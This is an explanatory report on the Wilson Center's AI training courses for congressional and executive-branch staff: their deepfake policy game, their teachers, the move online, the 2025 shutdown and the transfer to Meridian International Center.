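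One expert called marking techniques "rusty bullets". Both methods depend on cooperation from whoever makes the content, and someone planning a fraud can use an open-source model that adds no mark. Some experts therefore preferred to mark genuine material, which relies on honest people to label their work instead of expecting deceivers to label their fakes. But there is too much content to mark all of it, and an unmarked picture could be real or fake.

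Detection tools look for signs of AI in the content itself, so they can work on files with no mark. They also make mistakes, which matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 90 of them but flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 495 genuine videos, more than five for every fake it caught. Publishing a detector lets more people use it, including forgers, who can test their work against it.

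Media forensics specialists examine a file for inconsistencies, such as shadows that fall in different directions or traces of editing. They can explain their reasoning to a court or a committee, which many automatic detectors can't do. But a false video may reach millions of people before the specialists finish examining it.

Binder and Newbury concluded that governments and companies need several measures together, from the choice of training data to public education. That is sensible but gives an aide little help in deciding which measure to fund first. Marking AI-generated content is becoming law in Europe, where companies with generative AI systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people can't check these marks.

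### What the deepfake game leaves out

The experts repeatedly raised two uses of deepfakes that the game omits: sexual images of children and "revenge porn", which is sexual material shared without the subject's consent. The Wilson Center worried that the game's playful format, which puts a cat in charge, would make these subjects seem funny or treat them too briefly, and it covered AI-made child abuse images in a separate article.

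But it does change which remedies look important. A watermark may stop a viewer from believing a false political speech. It helps the victim of a sexual deepfake much less, because the victim is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is false. For child abuse images, the experts discussed restricting training data and changing the law. A lecturer would need to raise these cases, or staff might judge every remedy by whether it helps viewers spot a fake.

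The Center left out elections because it is nonpartisan, and noted that they were not a major theme in the interviews. Almost any real example would have embarrassed one party in a class with staff from both. But the participants worked for elected politicians, who are obvious targets for deepfakes, and an exercise about an invented candidate could have avoided embarrassing either party. The Center also moved beneficial uses, such as helping disabled people to represent themselves online, to a separate article.

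### Whether participants learned from them

The Wilson Center does not appear to have published any evaluation of what people learned from the three exercises. Its *About the Serious Games Initiative* lists several award nominations for *AI's Anatomy* in 2024, including for best game for government audiences at competitions in Bristol and Orlando. The nominations are evidence that other designers thought well of the game, but they don't show what players remember from it.

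The lecturer could have tested what participants learned from *AI's Anatomy* by asking them, before and after it, whether removing race from a model's inputs would prevent racial bias and what else they would want to know about the model. If more of them asked afterward what the developers had trained the model to predict, the class would have learned the main lesson of the 2019 study.

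## Who taught, and how classes moved online and back

An outside expert, whom the Wilson Center called a session leader, taught each weekly class. The Center told applicants that the session leaders were "top technologists and scholars" from the private, public and non-profit sectors, but it did not name them on its programme pages.

### How the Center recruited a teacher

The Wilson Center publicly advertised for a teacher at least once, for the class on national security. It listed the job with other contract work on its *Work with STIP* page (STIP is the Science and Technology Innovation Program). Applicants sent a cover letter, a résumé and a sample of a talk.

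The Wilson Center wanted an instructor with at least seven years of work in emerging technology policy, preferably with a background in civil or military service. It also wanted a master's degree, a doctorate or equivalent experience, and the subject could be economics or international affairs as well as AI. Someone who had never trained a neural network could therefore have taught the class, which is reasonable for a policy session that came after the technical ones. A former official may be able to explain why a promising system takes years to reach the armed forces. But people who have worked in defence may also assume that the military should adopt AI, and an aide who doubts this might have to argue the point alone.

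The speaker hired would write the presentation with the Center's staff and give it three times, presumably to three different groups. Before each class, the speaker and the staff would meet to revise the material in response to feedback. The speaker would also keep the reading list up to date and help alumni and the Center's main contacts in Congress and the agencies with questions on the subject.

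Applicants proposed their own pay. An expert whose employer counts public speaking as part of the job can ask for very little, while an independent researcher has to charge for preparation as well as the six hours in class. If the Center chose partly on price, this would have favoured people from companies and large institutions. The Center does not appear to have published what it paid or whom it hired.

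### Ben Buchanan and the programme staff

Ben Buchanan, then an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown University, seems to be the only person with a clear public record of teaching the Center's AI classes. In *Preparing for the Future*, his written testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on October 22, 2019 (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2019), he mentioned teaching "introductory classes on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity for congressional staff" at the Wilson Center. He did not use the name AI Lab, but the classes were almost certainly part of it, since it was the Center's introductory AI course for congressional staff at the time.

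Buchanan, who taught in the course, was already one of the Center's Global Fellows. He had also co-written a 2017 paper, "Machine Learning for Policymakers", which was good preparation for teaching legislative aides. The Center's profile of him, *Ben Buchanan*, lists his books on hacking and international relations but not the classes.

The testimony shows how one of the teachers explained AI to legislators, though it is not a record of what Buchanan taught. Buchanan began with the security of AI systems, which can have the same flaws as other software. Attackers can also trick a neural network into making bizarre errors or revealing confidential information. Buchanan then said that automation might make cyberattacks much faster, but stressed that this had not yet happened. On defence, Buchanan advised comparing any new AI tool with the tools already in use, many of which were also automated.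 An aide could make the same comparison when meeting with a vendor.

Several of the programme's staff are easier to identify than its teachers. Kellee Wicker directed the department and Elizabeth Newbury ran its games work. Sophie Goguichvili, who had been Jane Harman's speechwriter, managed the Tech Labs, according to the Wilson Center's *Sophie Goguichvili*. In early 2025 the Wilson Center told applicants to send questions to Goguichvili and Madison Binder. No public record shows that any of the four led a weekly class, though staff helped session leaders develop their material.

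Speakers at the Center's other events did not necessarily teach in the AI Lab either. For example, Nina Jankowicz and Melissa Griffith spoke at an event on deepfakes that led to a Wilson Center memo for congressional staff, *GANs, Deepfakes, and Synthetic Media*, but neither the event nor the memo was part of the course.

### Candour and outside scrutiny

The off-the-record rule probably made the teaching better, because beginners learn more from a frank account of a failure than from a polished talk. A serving official could describe a project that failed, and an engineer could admit a weakness in a company's product. In public, both might need their employer's permission and would probably stick to prepared remarks.

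This left only the participants able to judge whether the course was balanced. They knew who was speaking and could allow for it, but many had joined because they knew little about AI, so they would have had trouble noticing a missing argument. A teacher could also influence staff after the class, since the Center expected the national security speaker to keep helping them. In its advertisement, the Center did not ask applicants about clients or investments, though it may have done so later.

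It is also unclear who paid for the teaching. The Center advertised for a coordinator to keep the Tech Labs on target with "grant deliverables", meaning work promised to a funder, so at least some of the money came from grants. The Center did not name the funder in the advertisement.

The Center could have kept the discussion private and still published the teachers' names and reading lists. Buchanan told a House subcommittee about teaching there, with no obvious harm to the course. Some speakers might have refused to teach if their names were published, but the Center could have made exceptions for them.

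### Online classes from 2020

The first five AI series apparently met in a classroom. The course moved online in the summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and later returned to the classroom in stages.

| Dates | Series | Format announced |
|---|---|---|
| **June 12–July 24, 2020** | Congressional AI Lab | Online |
| **September 16–October 28, 2022** | Executive-branch AI Lab | Online |
| **Summer to winter 2024** | Two advanced series and one executive-branch AI Lab | Four classes in person, two on Zoom |
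| **March 21–September 5, 2025** | One advanced series and two AI Labs | Some classes in person |
| **June 22–August 3, 2026** | AI Lab at Meridian International Center | In person |

When the Wilson Center announced the move, it included comments it had chosen from two earlier participants. Allison called the course "some of the best training I've ever received" and praised the experts and the networking. Ryan said the course had helped an office decide which AI issues to prioritise and whether to sponsor AI bills.

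Ryan's comment is the more useful of the two because it describes an effect on an office's work, but nobody can follow it up without a surname or the name of a bill. Both people took the course before it moved online, so their praise for the networking is not evidence of how well networking would work online.

Online classes lasted well beyond the first summer. The executive-branch series in the fall of 2022 was entirely virtual, and the Center was still designing exercises for Zoom in March 2023. In May 2024, the Wilson Center still had a web page for applicants that listed classes as virtual unless otherwise noted.

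Meeting online probably made it easier to find teachers. An expert in California who had to give the same two-hour class three times could do so without spending two days travelling each time. Meeting online could also open the course to more participants, since most federal employees work outside the Washington area and members of Congress have staff in their home states. The Wilson Center did not require applicants for the 2022 series to be in Washington.

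The exercises and networking probably suffered online. A confused participant can stay quiet on Zoom, whereas a lecturer in a classroom can see that someone is stuck and walk over to help. Conversation before and after class also mostly disappears. The off-the-record rule is harder to keep too, because an aide may be listening at a desk in a shared office where colleagues can overhear.

### Partly back in the classroom

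For the three series it first announced for the second half of 2024, the Wilson Center planned four classes in its own building and two on Zoom, but did not say which would be online. The sensible choice would have been to hold the workshop in person and use Zoom only for speakers who lived far away.

Only two classes were online, so participants had to attend at least three in person to meet the attendance rule. Staff in regional offices could no longer complete the course without travelling to Washington. The Center got most of the benefits of a classroom and could still invite two distant speakers, but it lost much of the wider access that online teaching had offered.

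When the Wilson Center moved the start of the winter series from October 25 to November 1, it promised only "more" classes in person and no longer gave a number. Its plan for the advanced course also changed. On an application form with a January 10 deadline, probably for early 2025, the Center described six in-person classes and gave priority to people who could attend all of them. It later announced an advanced series starting on March 21 with only some classes in person. The Center gave no reason, but it is difficult to find six experts who can all come to Washington on particular Fridays.

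The Wilson Center promised a mix of formats for all three series in 2025. It also advertised debates and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. Both are much easier in person. A photograph on the same page shows two participants sharing a computer screen, and another on the Center's Tech Labs page shows a full room with "AI 101" on the screens. The Center did not explain how the weekly networking event would work when the class met on Zoom.

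### The shutdown in spring 2025

On March 14, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Wilson Center and six other bodies to eliminate every function that the law did not require, as far as the law allowed, and to reduce the rest to a minimum (*Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, Federal Register, 2025). The Center had started the Tech Labs on its own initiative, so they were almost certainly among the functions it had to end.

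Less than three weeks later, in the week of March 31, a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, arrived at the Center. Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump’s takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that the Center's Republican leader stepped down, most staff went on leave, fellows received termination notices and planned events did not go ahead. The Center said in an email that it was complying with the order, according to High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order*.

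About 130 people lost access to their email and went on paid leave, and only five posts remained: a president, two federal employees and two research fellows. These details come from a New York Times report summarised in the Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. The Center was also to return private donations, which could have ended the Tech Labs even if some of their staff had stayed, because the programme relied at least partly on grants.

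The first two classes of the spring advanced series were scheduled for March 21 and 28, after the order but before the team arrived, so they may well have taken place. The third was scheduled for Friday, April 4, the day after the staff went on leave. The Center very likely did not hold that class or the three after it. If it did not, nobody in the group could have attended the five classes needed to become an alumnus of the advanced course.

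Applications for the summer congressional series had opened on March 31, just as the team was arriving. The staff handling applications would soon lose access to their email. There is no public evidence that this series or the summer executive-branch series took place, and the five remaining employees could hardly have run either. The Center probably held at most two of the 18 classes it announced for 2025.

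### Meridian International Center

The course survived because Wicker, who was in charge of it, moved to a new institution. Meridian International Center, a nonpartisan centre for diplomacy founded in 1960, hired Wicker as its vice president for technology, innovation and space.

On October 14, 2025, Meridian held a reception with SeedAI, a non-profit that works on AI policy for local communities, to welcome the Tech Labs. Alumni of the course attended. Newbury had moved to SeedAI from the Wilson Center, and Wicker sat on its board, according to Meridian's *Kellee Wicker*. Two of the people who had shaped the course therefore still had ties to it, which helps explain why so much of the format survived.

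Teresa Carlson, a Meridian trustee who gave the opening toast with Wicker, is also president of the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. This doesn't show that investors have any say in the classes, but it is another reason to publish the teachers' names. Outsiders could then see how many of them work for companies or investors with a stake in AI policy.

Meridian International Center has reversed the old rule on format, so classes now meet in person unless it says otherwise. In the summer of 2026, it scheduled its Monday morning classes at its Washington headquarters, with breakfast. Breakfast lets participants talk without staying late, which may suit parents better than a Friday evening event. But Meridian's building is farther from the Capitol than the Wilson Center's was, and people who work outside Washington can no longer join from their desks.

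Meridian International Center says Tech Labs has 1,500 alumni, roughly 300 more than the Wilson Center reported in the spring of 2025. The additional 300 would fill 12 series of 25 people, far more than the two organisations seem to have run since then. Meridian may have admitted larger groups or counted people differently.

The biggest change is the two-day pilot course Meridian planned for embassy staff and employees of multilateral organisations. Meridian made both days compulsory, which is stricter than the usual rule, but missing one would mean missing half the course. Meridian does not appear to have said whether the pilot went ahead.

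Meridian promised the diplomats "candid discussion" too, which may be harder with this group. Diplomats report useful information to their governments as part of their job, and an American official teaching the class would know that. Meridian was right to teach diplomats separately, because congressional aides might also say less with foreign officials in the room.
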